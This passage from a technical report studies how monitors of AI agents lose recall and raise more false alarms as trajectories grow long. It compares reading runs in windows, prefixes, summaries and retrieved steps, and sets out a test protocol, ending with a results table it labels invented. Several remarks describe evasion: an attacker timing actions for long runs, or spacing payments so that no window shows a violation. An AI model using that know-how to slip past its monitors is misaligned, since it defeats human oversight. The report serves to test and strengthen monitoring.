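The expected squared error is at least the variance of the summed noise. That variance is the sum of the individual variances, which is at least σ²T, plus twice the sum of the covariances. At most kT pairs of steps are close enough to be correlated, and each pair contributes at least −ρ, so

E[Δ²] ≥ σ²T − 2kρT = (σ² − 2kρ)T.

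With σ² = 0.01, k = 2 and ρ = 0.001, the bound is 0.12 for 20 steps and 1.2 for 200. The square roots are about 0.35 and 1.10, so the estimated probability is typically off by a factor of at least 1.4 in the 20-step solution and 3 in the 200-step one. Noise alone makes the typical log-error grow with the square root of the number of steps, T. The log-error grows faster, in proportion to T, if the PRM underrates every step by the same percentage.

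For PRMs that write out their checks, random variation in the text adds at least τ² to the average variance, and the bound becomes (σ² + τ² − 2kρ)T.

An outcome model makes one estimate for the whole solution, so it has a single error with a systematic part and a noise part. Lee and colleagues assume that the variance of the noise never exceeds a constant, whatever the solution's length. The expected squared error is then at most that constant plus the mean squared systematic error, and T does not appear in this bound.

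### How much the theorem establishes

The contrast between the two kinds of model depends heavily on these assumptions. The proof for step-scoring models derives growth from noise at each step, while the proof for outcome models assumes that the noise does not grow with length. The outcome-model proof also allows the systematic error to grow with length. An outcome model has to read the whole solution, and experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that longer inputs alone can make it read less accurately.

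The noise assumption is also odd for a PRM that only returns a number. Once trained, such a model gives a solution the same score every time, so its noise for that solution is zero. The assumption makes sense if the noise refers to differences between training runs, for example, but then the theorem describes a typical PRM rather than a particular one.

The theorem concerns the product, but Lee and colleagues' experiments with number-returning PRMs used the minimum. The minimum doesn't add up the errors of all steps, although its false alarms can still accumulate. A large log-error also may not affect the decision, since probability estimates of one in a thousand and one in a million would both lead to rejection.

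In ProcessBench, 15.3% of all solutions contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. Lee and colleagues found that PRMs were particularly poor at recognizing such answers as right. They count this as a failure, but a monitor meant to find faulty reasoning may be correct to flag these solutions.

### Support from the experiments

Lee and colleagues trained two outcome models and two PRMs. One of each type returns a number, and the other writes out its checks. They tested how well each model predicted whether the final answer was right, using solutions of 1 to 162 steps. As solutions got longer, both PRMs lost considerably more F1 than the outcome models. Right answers also become rarer in longer solutions, which can lower F1 for all four models, so the difference between models is more informative than the decline itself.

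The paper also compares the average number of steps in each domain with the gain from using the model instead of a majority vote. The table includes the accuracy from picking one of 16 solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B. A majority vote over those solutions scores 57.5%.

| Model | Correlation between length and gain | Accuracy with 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model, returns a number | 0.316 | 64.9% |
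| PRM, returns a number | −0.058 | 64.9% |
| Outcome model, writes out checks | 0.399 | 70.0% |
| PRM, writes out checks | −0.608 | 64.3% |

With 14 domains, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for the PRM that writes out its checks does. The other PRM shows essentially no relationship with length and is as accurate as its outcome counterpart. This is weak support for a theorem that predicts a disadvantage that grows with length.

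The PRM that writes out its checks may have another problem, a shortage of long solutions in its training data. To create that data, Lee and colleagues had a language model check solutions and kept only the checks that agreed with the step labels. Long solutions rarely survived this filter. The PRM's gains tended to be smaller in domains where the filter had changed the distribution of solution lengths more (a correlation of −0.625), so the shortage is a plausible cause. However, relaxing the filter raised the share of surviving checks from 28.0% to 45.5%, which removed only part of the shortage, and improved accuracy by only 0.6 points.

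### A few long runs with most of the steps

Run lengths in real use are very uneven, and this affects any average. Suppose 90% of runs have 20 steps and 10% have 400. Per hundred runs, that is 1,800 steps in short runs and 4,000 in long ones, so the long runs hold 69% of all steps. If recall is 95% in short runs and 60% in long ones, it averages

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 91.5% over runs, and

0.31 × 95% + 0.69 × 60% = 70.9% over steps.

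A monitor's overall recall is the average of its recall in each length group, weighted by the share of bad steps in that group. This equals the average over runs if every run is equally likely to contain one bad step, for example because attackers gain control of sessions at random and attack once. If an agent instead makes dangerous mistakes at a constant rate per step, 69% of them occur in long runs, and the monitor catches 70.9% overall. An attacker who can choose when to act would wait for a long run, where recall is 60%.

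An average over runs can hide a complete failure on long ones. If the monitor missed every bad step in the 400-step runs, its average recall over runs would still be 85.5%.

False alarms concentrate in the long runs as well. At an independent rate of 0.5% per step, the monitor flags 9.5% of clean short runs and 87% of clean long ones, or 17% overall. Half of the flagged runs come from the 10% of runs that are long. Using the mean length of 58 steps in the formula would give 25% instead of 17%, so the average length isn't enough to predict reviewers' workload.

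Recall varies with length in some tests. In *StepShield* (2026), which measures whether detectors catch rogue agents in time, a language-model judge scores 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. If 90% of runs were short and 10% were long, its average score would be about 0.69 weighting each run equally and 0.65 weighting each step equally (taking the middle of each range as the length). These two averages are close because the long runs are only about three times as long as the short ones.

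Real run lengths vary much more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in one turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median is about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, when it was about 60 times the median. It then declined somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled. These figures measure time, not steps, and a session can contain several turns.

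Counts of actions show a similar tail. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and turns averaged about 10 actions, though some had over 100. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a coding benchmark with simulated users, trials average about 7 user messages, but one of the longest had 27 and took the agent over 1,000 steps.

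*TraceLab* (2026) measured how long coding agents' tool calls take, and its results show how much the weighting can matter. For Claude, calls longer than a minute were 4.9% of all calls but 92% of the total time. A randomly chosen moment of tool use is therefore very likely to fall within a slow call, even though a typical call takes less than a second.

Sampling can introduce the same weighting unnoticed. For its study of agents built on its public API, Anthropic drew individual tool calls at random, which it acknowledges overrepresents deployments with many calls. Its finding that only 0.8% of actions appear irreversible is therefore an average over actions. The share of runs with at least one irreversible action could be much higher, for the same reason that a monitor with a small false-positive rate per step can flag most long runs.

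## Reading a trajectory in parts

A few long runs can account for most of an agent's steps, and monitors that read whole transcripts miss more attacks as transcripts grow. An operator can give the monitor less to read at once. The main options are fixed windows, repeated checks of the growing prefix, running summaries, and retrieval of selected original steps.

Ways of reading a trajectory in parts differ in which evidence they can lose. In the earlier example of the deleted folder, a monitor needs to see the user's remark at step 3 that the folder holds the only copy of the data, the variable that stores the folder's name at step 110, and the deletion through that variable at step 240.

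### Fixed windows

A monitor with a fixed window reads a set number of consecutive steps and judges only those steps. Overlapping the windows keeps neighboring steps together. If 40-step windows start every 20 steps, two steps always share a window when they are up to 20 apart, share one about half the time when they are 30 apart, and never share one when they are 40 or more apart. The three steps in the example therefore never appear together, so the deletion looks like routine cleanup to the monitor.

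*ContextWeaver* (2026) describes the effect of such a loss on a coding agent that kept only its last six tool results in context. The agent read the relevant files in its first 30 steps, lost them, and kept searching for the same setting. Of its 110 steps, 33 repeated an earlier command word for word, and it ran out of budget without editing a file. The agent could tell that it lacked the file and look again, but a monitor reading only steps 221 to 260 has no sign that step 3 matters.

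Software can also cut text within a step by truncating long tool results before the model reads them. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) replayed 864 recorded results, keeping only the beginning of any that exceeded a length limit. This damaged every result over the limit, but those were only 2.5% of the total. Lists of running processes exceeded the limit half the time and small summaries only 1% of the time, so a check of typical steps would hardly reveal the problem.

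Limits on whole sessions have a similar effect. Among 45 transcripts of AI coding sessions in *Soei* (2026), six were larger than 2 mebibytes (roughly 2 million characters), and those six held 48.1% of the data. A monitor that loads at most 2 mebibytes of history would truncate only the six longest sessions.

### Growing prefixes and binary search

A prefix monitor receives every step up to the current one, so it misses only what comes later. At step 240 its input includes all three steps of the example, but it also includes the rest of the run so far, and the monitor may still fail to connect the three in an input that long. Checking only every 20 steps also delays the alarm, since an action at step 21 is not checked until step 40.

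Repeated checks caught more attacks in Martin and Roger's tests, but it is unclear whether they help a monitor identify the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Who&When, compares three ways of having GPT-4o read the hand-crafted runs. GPT-4o found the faulty step in 4.4% of runs when it read each run all at once, in 7.9% when it read growing prefixes, and in 6.9% with a binary search, in which it repeatedly picked the half it judged to contain the mistake until one step was left. There were fewer than 60 runs, so these differences amount to about two runs at most. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

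*The Answer Is Not the Argument* found the opposite. Its monitors identified the exact step in 26.1% of cases when they read the finished trace and 19.6% when they judged one prefix after another. A single reading also worked better on LongRCA Bench. Later steps may help with diagnosis. In Zhang and colleagues' test, they clearly helped the model name the responsible agent, which it did in 57.0% of runs with the full text and 36.0% with prefixes.

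Binary search has two further weaknesses. It assumes that the run contains a mistake, and it cannot recover from a wrong choice. A 200-step run requires about eight choices. If each choice is right 90% of the time, the search ends at the right step only 43% of the time.

### Running summaries

A running summary replaces the older part of the record. At each update, a model writes a new summary from the previous one and the newest steps, and the monitor bases its verdict on the new summary. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) uses this design in a web-browsing agent. Its summarizer keeps details about the current subgoal and describes completed ones briefly, so the summary stays about the same length however long the task runs. It also compares the agent's planned actions with stored expert knowledge and inserts a correction if they conflict.

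If a summary omits something, no later check can use it. In the example, the summarizer has to decide at step 20 whether to keep a remark about a folder, 220 steps before the remark matters. If it updates the summary every 20 steps and has a 95% chance of keeping the remark each time, the remark has a 57% chance of surviving the eleven updates before the deletion.

Summaries can also introduce errors. In the sessions that *Soei* examined, 40 of 3,548 edit requests (1.1%) never received confirmation of success. A summary that recorded edits when the agent requested them would list these 40 as made, even though they may have failed.

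### Retrieval of original steps

Retrieval starts from an index of the run, such as one-line summaries of the steps or a graph of steps that touch the same file. A program or the monitor uses the index to choose steps, and the monitor reads those in their original wording. A detail missing from the index is still in the record, but the monitor won't see it unless the step containing it is chosen for another reason. In LongRCA Bench, the retrieved text lacked the root error in more than a third of runs.

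*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds such an index without calling a language model. For trajectories, a program links each request to the agent's actions and responses, groups these by task, and marks the latest group as current. The researchers tested it on 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to identify the decision behind the objection and the evidence for it.

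Seven of eight models scored higher at identifying the decision when they read the index instead of the original record, and the average across all eight rose from 42% to 47%. The index also helped every model locate the evidence. The program keeps each piece of evidence and its place in the run, so these gains probably come from better organization more than from shorter input.

### The cost of a 200-step run

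Suppose a run has 200 steps of 2,500 tokens each, or 0.5 million tokens in total. A monitor that rereads the whole prefix after every step reads 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 steps' worth of text, or about 50 million tokens. If it rereads the prefix only every 20 steps, it reads 1,100 steps' worth. If it instead reads nine 40-step windows that start 20 steps apart, it reads 360 steps' worth.

| Way of reading | Input tokens | Of these, reusable from a cache | Cost in full-price tokens |
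|---|---|---|---|
| One full reading | 0.5M | 0 | 0.5M |
| Whole prefix after every step | 50.25M | 49.75M | 5.5M |
| Whole prefix every 20 steps | 2.75M | 2.25M | 0.73M |
| 40-step windows moved by 20 steps | 0.9M | 0 | 0.9M |
| Summary of 5,000 tokens, updated every 20 steps | 0.55M | 0 | 0.55M |
| Model-written index, then 20 original steps | 0.56M | 0 | 0.56M |

The last two columns show the effect of caching. A provider can store a model's intermediate results for the beginning of an input and reuse them when a later input begins with exactly the same text. The table assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Growing prefixes benefit most, because each one begins with the full text of the previous one. Windows begin at different steps, so the provider can reuse almost nothing. Without caching, checking the prefix every 20 steps costs three times as much as using windows,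 but with caching it costs less.

To get this discount, the operator has to put anything that changes between checks, such as a question about the newest step, after the transcript. Caches also expire, so if the agent waits an hour for a test to finish, the next reading may be charged at full price. Caching doesn't shorten the input, so it doesn't help a monitor that overlooks evidence in long inputs.

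Generating the verdicts also costs money. If a monitor writes 500 tokens of reasoning at each of 200 checks, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the reasoning alone costs as much as reading the full trajectory once.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many tokens their three methods used without caching. One full reading used an average of 17,106 tokens, binary search 34,659 and growing prefixes 87,720. Binary search uses about twice as many tokens as one full reading because each step reads half as much text as the one before. Growing prefixes use only about five times as many because the judge stops at the first step it marks as wrong. The most accurate method first used a full reading to pick the responsible agent and then checked that agent's steps one by one. It found 12.3% of the faulty steps, or about seven, but used 149,177 tokens per run.

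### How TRAJDEBUG follows errors through a run

*TRAJDEBUG*, from August 2026, combines summaries with a record of what became of each error. It aims to find the critical error in a failed run, meaning the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Annotators found 381 local errors in 50 failed runs, including one critical error per run. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205 (61.9%), 104 (31.4%) persisted to the end, and 22 (6.6%) remained but had no later effect.

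These shares are approximate. The researchers report that they kept an error's outcome label only if all three annotators agreed. But all 331 errors have a label, and the annotators' agreement was only 0.378 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the researchers must have settled many cases in some other way.

The system first has a language model write three versions of every step, with limits of 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. The model has to copy names, numbers and constraints exactly. A detector then examines each step along with the earlier ones, with nearby steps shown in more detail than distant ones. The system discards any error report that doesn't quote both the faulty statement and the text it contradicts, which may be the task instructions, an earlier result or another part of the same step. This prevents vague accusations, but the detector also can't report a contradiction if the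 shortest version left out the relevant sentence. A 2,500-token step has about 10,000 characters, so the 600-character version keeps about 6% of it.

Next, the system groups reports about the same constraint or fact, and a language model checks for later repairs and lasting effects. The table shows which errors remain candidates.

| Did the agent repair the error? | Lasting effect | Still a candidate? |
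|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | No |
| Yes | The repair took more than half the run | Yes |
| No | An irreversible change, or traces in later steps or the final state | Yes |
| No | None | No |

Finally, a language model compares the candidates and picks the one that best explains the failure. In one 49-step run, a customer with $200 to spend wanted better seats. The detector reported 15 problems, which the system grouped into nine errors, four of which were candidates. At step 13, the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline required the same cabin class on all flights in a booking. The other two candidates were failed attempts to pay for this upgrade. The system chose step 25, as the human annotators had, whereas a rule that picked the earliest candidate would have selected step 13.

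Using Qwen3-235B, TRAJDEBUG found an average of 34.1% of critical errors across seven sets of failed runs. With a single prompt, the same model found 25.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 31.3%. As runs got longer, the accuracy of the other methods fell from 35–50% to below 15%, while TRAJDEBUG's stayed just above 20%. The length groups contain different kinds of tasks, which may explain part of the decline. Comparing methods on the same long runs avoids this problem. On SWE-bench Pro, where runs average 120 steps, TRAJDEBUG found 21 of 86 critical errors, and Qwen3-235B with a single prompt found 15.

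Some of that advantage may arise because the single-prompt methods received truncated logs and so may never have seen some of the errors. When the researchers gave TRAJDEBUG truncated logs instead of its three versions of each step, its average on two of the datasets fell from 38.6% to 17.6%. Without any of TRAJDEBUG's components, the model scored 30.1%. TRAJDEBUG's later stages therefore lowered the score when they worked from truncated text, perhaps because the detector couldn't quote the text that had been removed.

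The approach also uses many tokens. For the 200-step run above, writing the three versions and running the detector would take roughly 4 million input tokens if every version reached its length limit, and the later stages would add more.

The researchers also gave each diagnosis to the agent and had it retry the failed task. This raised the average success rate from 78.1% to 88.9%. Diagnoses from a single prompt raised it to 87.3%, so better localization added little in this test.

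### CodeTracer and causal error graphs

*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses retrieval to diagnose failed coding runs. A program turns the run's files into a uniform list of steps and arranges them in a tree with a short summary of each. Steps that only read or search stay at the same level, and steps that change the code or its environment start a new branch. A language model uses the tree to find suspicious places and opens the original steps there one at a time. It may label a step as wrong only after opening it, and it is told not to scan the whole file.

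This method raised GPT-5's F1 for finding wrong steps from 18.8% with the raw log to 48.0%, and reduced the model's token use from 58,500 to 31,100. A simpler version without the tree or the adaptable log parser scored 19.3%.

According to the paper's appendix, CodeTracer's advantage over the simpler version grows with length, from 1.2 points on runs of up to 15 steps to 3.8 on medium-length runs and 5.1 on runs of more than 40. These gaps cannot average out to the 24 to 30 points in the main results, where the advantage also shrinks from easy to hard runs with all three models tested. F1 also seems to be calculated differently for the simpler version in the main results, but that accounts for only 3 to 4 points. Until Li and colleagues explain the conflict, the claim of a growing advantage has little support.

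*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tests another way to organize a trace. An agent builds a causal error graph, which links each error to the step where it occurred, to the errors it caused and to the final failure. The graph lists harmless anomalies separately. The table shows how closely the graphs matched the reference graphs, by number of events in the trace. The baseline was a general coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) that received the trace already divided into events.

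| Model and method | About 9 events | About 23 events | About 72 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, baseline | 23.0% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, graph-building agent | 22.9% | 17.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, baseline | 9.1% | 3.9% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.5, graph-building agent | 17.7% | 15.0% | 17.8% |

Scores do not decline steadily with trace length, and the graph-building agent has its largest advantage on medium traces. However, the scoring may hide a decline. Every system scores zero on the 15 of 100 traces whose reference graphs contain no errors. Ten of these 15 come from customer-service tasks, which have short traces, so they probably lower the scores in the first column.

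### Violations that no single part shows

The main objection to reading a trajectory in parts is that a violation may not be visible in any single part. Suppose payments totalling more than $5,000 to one supplier need approval, and an agent pays the same supplier $2,000 at steps 30, 100 and 170. No 40-step window contains two of the payments, and each payment alone is permitted. The limit Xu derived for whole transcripts applies to each window, so if windows from bad and harmless runs look statistically the same, judging them separately is no better than chance. An agent that knows the window's length can also space out its actions deliberately.

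The monitor can report facts from each window instead of a verdict. If it lists the payments in each window, a program can add them to get the $6,000 total. Each entry needs its step number so that a payment in two overlapping windows isn't counted twice. The ledger in the bank-transfer study worked this way, but someone had to specify in advance which facts to record.

Retrieval can help when the relevant steps share something a program can trace. In the folder example, a program could follow the variable from step 240 back to step 110, then search for the folder's name and find step 3. The monitor would then have all the evidence in a few thousand tokens. The search would fail if the user had described the folder without naming it.

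A monitor can catch many violations that build up over several steps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a monitor designed to find the consequences of an agent's actions caught 69 of 80 such violations, compared with 38 of 40 that were confined to one place. The difference of 9 percentage points is in the expected direction but too small to be statistically significant with so few cases. Human reviewers missed more of the violations that built up over several steps. They approved 22 of the 80 when the approval screen was designed to show consequences, compared with 29 on the other screen.

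A full reading puts all three payments in the input, but the monitor still has to identify them and add them up, and leading monitors have missed even single blatant commands in long transcripts. An operator could use windows to catch single dangerous actions, and one full reading or a ledger to catch harm that adds up across actions. For the 200-step run, windows plus a full reading would take 1.4 million input tokens, about half as many as checking the whole prefix every 20 steps without caching. However, each reading can raise its own false alarms.

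## How to test whether a monitor holds up with depth

The most direct way to test the effect of depth is to put the same dangerous step into short and long versions of the same run. The protocol here combines controls that researchers have mostly used separately. No one appears to have published a monitor test that includes all of them. The lengths and sample sizes are suggestions. The protocol is for monitors of AI agents, but most of it also applies to process reward models.

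### Settle the question on short runs

A good test starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a monitor that flags 2% of clean short runs loses more than 10 percentage points of recall when the same runs are 400,000 tokens longer. The tester chooses the acceptable loss, here 10 points, in advance. A small test often finds no significant drop just because it has too few cases, so the monitor passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss is below that limit.

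The next step is to write the monitor's prompt and set the alarm threshold on a separate set of short runs, then keep both fixed. If the monitor can return scores, saving them makes it possible to check whether a lower threshold could have recovered any lost recall.

The software that serves the model should stay the same too. *trajectory-judge* reran one judge's prompt two months later on a newer version of that software, and the judge's flags on the same 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23. If a tester ran the judge on the short versions in August and the long ones in October, a change like this could look like an effect of length. Judging all versions in one period and in random order is safer.

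A test must also ensure that the monitor receives the step it is judging. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that left out every tool call when it turned recorded runs into text. This made 53 of 60 judged steps blank, but the automatic checks still passed. Claude Opus 5 judged 30 wrong steps in two versions of each run. It flagged 2 when the text ended at the step and 17 when the text included the rest of the run, so later context appeared to help a lot. With the tool calls restored, it flagged 20 and 22, respectively. The verdicts alone might not have exposed the problem, since GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of 26 blank wrong steps and 22 of 27 blank correct ones. A simple precaution is to search for the planted step in every version of the exact text sent to the monitor.

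### Build the grid

The test starts with a short run that contains one dangerous step. That step, the steps around it and any facts needed to judge it form a fixed block. The tester then makes a clean twin by swapping the dangerous action for a harmless one of the same form, such as an upload to the company's own server instead of an outside one. Adding 0, 100,000 or 400,000 tokens before the block and, independently, 0, 100,000 or 400,000 after it gives nine combinations. Testing a prefix monitor requires only the three with nothing after the block.

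Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, used an early version of this design for question answering. They placed the two facts needed to answer each question at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or apart from each other. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 68% as the inputs grew to 3,000 tokens. Their models are old, but their padding rules are still useful. The relevant text stays the same in every version, the padding never contradicts it, and the tester controls where the relevant text goes.

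Three kinds of padding cover different risks. Suppose the planted step uploads a customer database to an outside server.

- **Unrelated work** consists of harmless sessions from other projects.
- **Continued work on the same task** consists of further harmless steps on the same project. It most resembles a real long session, and it tests whether a long record of good conduct makes the monitor lenient. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that judges often failed to penalize a final safety violation after a series of harmless turns.
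- **Harmless near-matches** resemble the dangerous step, such as uploads of log files to servers that the task allows.

It is hard to predict which kind of added text will lower accuracy most. Levy and colleagues expected unrelated book text to be easier to ignore than paragraphs resembling the relevant ones, but for most models it lowered accuracy more. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found the opposite with small open-weight models that had to recall a code assigned to a word. For one of them, 32,000 tokens of neutral text barely lowered accuracy, while statements in the same format as the answer cut it to between 11% and 21%.

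Most of Liu's loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same word. These statements give the question two possible answers, so part of the loss may reflect ambiguity rather than a failure of attention. To avoid this problem in a monitor test, near-matches must not change the correct verdict. If the planted step deletes a folder, the padding can include deletions of other folders, but not a remark that the first folder has a backup.

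Pad each clean twin with exactly the same text as the bad run. With b tokens before the block and a tokens after it, every cell then has a recall R(b, a), a false-positive rate F(b, a) and a difference

D(b, a) = R(b, a) − F(b, a).

*trajectory-judge* calls this difference paired discrimination (D), and one of its judges shows why recall isn't enough. The judge saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that changed neither text, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the clean versions just as often, so D was zero.

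If D falls but the saved scores still rank bad runs above their clean twins as reliably as in short runs, the threshold is the problem. The monitor should also report which step it flagged. Otherwise, an alarm triggered by the padding will count as a successful detection.

In the full design, each run and its clean twin have 25 versions each: one without padding and eight for each of the three kinds of padding. With 140 pairs, that requires 7,000 readings, or about 2.7 billion input tokens if each original run has 20,000 tokens. Using unrelated work as padding in every cell and the other two kinds only in the largest cell would halve the token count.

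### Compare each run with itself

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang showed this in *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026) with eight models and four sets of exam-style and factual questions. They put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question. For each question, they sampled 20 answers without this text and 20 with it, using ten different versions of the text.

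On one exam set, GPT-4.1's average accuracy didn't change at all. But on the tenth of questions where it lost the most, accuracy fell by about 20 points, and gains on other questions made up for the losses. If Δ(i) is the change in accuracy on question i, the paper's measure of instability over N questions is

I = (|Δ(1)| + |Δ(2)| + … + |Δ(N)|) / N.

Gains and losses can't cancel in this sum, but random variation between answers makes it positive even if the added text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing both groups of answers from the runs without added text. For GPT-4.1, the instability was 6.5 points and the noise 2.2, which leaves 4.3. The loss on the worst tenth was 30.7 points, or 19.7 after they subtracted 11.0 for noise.

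The questions that changed differed between models, and the average correlation between models on that exam set was zero. They also differed by padding length. For GPT-5.4, the effects of adding 10 and 10,000 tokens were almost uncorrelated (0.08), so a test with short padding wouldn't have identified the questions that long padding affected. Having GPT-4.1 reason step by step reduced its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

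These models answered questions rather than monitoring agents, so the size of the effect may differ for monitors. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested safety judges, and irrelevant context barely changed most judges' average F1. Individual verdicts could still have flipped in both directions, because such changes can cancel out in the average.

In each cell, a monitor test should count the attacks that the monitor caught without padding but missed with it, and those it missed without padding but caught with it. The monitor should also judge the unpadded runs twice. If its two verdicts on the same text differ in 4% of cases, a similar rate of disagreement after padding is no evidence of an effect.

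### How many cases each cell needs

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of attacks in one cell and 15% in another. To detect a difference between miss rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it) at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent cases. Here that is 7.85 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 137. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates calculations of this kind.

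Using the same runs in both cells can lower the number of runs needed. If padding turns 12% of attacks from caught to missed and 2% from missed to caught, about 108 runs are enough, each used in both cells. McNemar's test is suitable here, and it uses only the cases that changed. With 12 changes one way and 2 the other, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 1.3% if both directions were equally likely.

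Changes in the false positive rate take more data to detect because the rates are lower. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate requires about 1,140 clean runs per cell. A tester who can't collect that many for every cell could add clean runs to only the shortest cell and one or two of the longest.

A monitor with a perfect test score may also have a nonzero error rate. If its true miss rate were 4.9%, it would still have a 5% chance of catching all 60 attacks in a test. In *trajectory-judge*, one judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but the 95% interval for its false alarm rate reached 3.6%.

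These calculations assume independent cases, but steps from the same run share a task, an agent and often the same mistake. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the standard error in such clusters. When clusters are the same size, a simpler rule of thumb is to multiply the required number of steps by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of steps per run and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same run. With five steps per run and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 3, so 137 independent cases become 411 steps from about 82 runs. Asking the monitor about the same step several times doesn't add independent cases either.

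Cases can be related in less obvious ways, such as by sharing the same wording. *trajectory-judge* planted 50 invented promises in the agent's replies but used only four different sentences. One judge caught one of the sentences all 8 times and the other three only once in 42 attempts, so the sample is closer to four independent cases than to 50.

A bootstrap that resamples whole runs accounts for this dependence. A program draws runs at random with replacement, keeps every version of each run it draws, recalculates all the results, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program should draw runs that share a task as a group, as Xia and colleagues did when they resampled 22 groups instead of 30 separate runs. If a cell has no misses, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, so that cell needs an exact binomial interval.

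A grid also involves many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. It helps to choose one main comparison before the test and correct the rest for multiple testing, for example with Holm's method, available in *evalci*.

### Add naturally long runs

Padding can't reproduce everything about a long session, so the test also needs real long runs with labeled late steps. Judge each of them in three versions:

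1. The complete run.
2. The run cut off just after the labeled step.
3. The run up to that step, without the earlier material that isn't needed to judge it.

For the third version, annotators should mark the necessary facts before they see any of the monitor's verdicts. Another person should then confirm that the shortened text still supports the label. Since all three versions come from the same run, a change in the mix of tasks can't explain a difference between them. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, by contrast, judges' accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, but the longer runs may also have involved different tasks.

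Clean steps need the same treatment, because later text can prevent false alarms. After Xia and colleagues had restored the tool calls, the four judges other than Opus 5 flagged 32 of 120 correct steps when the text ended at the step, and only 15 when they saw the rest of the run. Flags on wrong steps fell less, from 79 to 70. (Each judge saw the same 30 correct and 30 wrong steps.)

Shortening the earlier text can also help or hurt. In *StepShield*, a judge's recall was 58% with only the current step, 62% with the five preceding steps and 60% with all preceding steps. No run was longer than 20 steps, so these small differences are weak evidence about the best choice for a run of 400.

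### Find the cause of a decline

A monitor may catch a step in a short run and miss it in a long one for three main reasons. The evidence may be in the monitor's input but not affect its verdict (lost attention). A necessary fact may be missing from the input, for example because software truncated the text. Or the step may be at a position that was rare in the monitor's training. The table shows how much recall should return under each explanation after a change to the long run.

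| Change to the long run | Lost attention | Missing evidence | Unfamiliar position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete harmless text from the monitor's input, add nothing | Most | None | Most |
| Replace near-matches with unrelated text of equal length | Much | None | Little |
| Tell the monitor which step to judge | Much | None | Little |
| Put the necessary facts next to the step, keep the length | Some | Most | Little |

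No single row is enough to identify the cause. Deleting text shortens the input and also moves the step to a more familiar position, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of position. The changes in the second and third rows leave the step where it was, so they can separate the two. Several causes may also operate at once, in which case each change will recover only part of the lost accuracy.

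With an open-weight monitor, a tester can measure attention directly. Liu recorded the share of attention that selected parts of each model gave to the evidence. This share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, and input length explained 2% to 8%. In one model, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 35%, then rose steeply. Liu didn't manipulate attention, so these are correlations.

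Masking padding while keeping the gap it created, as Du and colleagues did, is a less reliable way to isolate the effect of length, so a masked test needs a version with the same text visible. In Liu's retrieval task, one model's accuracy fell by 46 points when 32,000 tokens of neutral text were masked, but did not fall when the same text was visible. Models don't encounter empty gaps in training, so masking may have caused part of the loss in Du and colleagues' masked runs, although visible filler also lowered accuracy in their tests. The disagreement is not settled, because Liu used mostly very small models and had no visible comparison beyond about 4,000 tokens for the exam questions that Du and colleagues had used.

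The best way to confirm that unfamiliar positions cause the drop in recall is to retrain the monitor with more long runs and test it again on the same grid. If recall recovers only at the lengths added to the training data, position is the likely cause.

### A sample report

The results below are invented. They describe 140 attacks and their matching clean runs, padded with unrelated work. The last two columns compare each cell with the same runs without padding.

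| Tokens before | Tokens after | Recall | False-positive rate | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 2.1% | – | – |
| 0 | 100,000 | 92.9% | 2.1% | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 400,000 | 87.9% | 2.9% | 12 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 94.3% | 2.1% | 4 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 90.0% | 2.9% | 9 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 400,000 | 81.4% | 2.9% | 20 | 1 |
| 400,000 | 0 | 91.4% | 2.9% | 8 | 3 |
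| **400,000** | **100,000** | **60.0%** | **3.6%** | **50** | **1** |
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 77.1% | 3.6% | 27 | 2 |
| Mean of the nine cells | | 85.6% | 2.8% | | |

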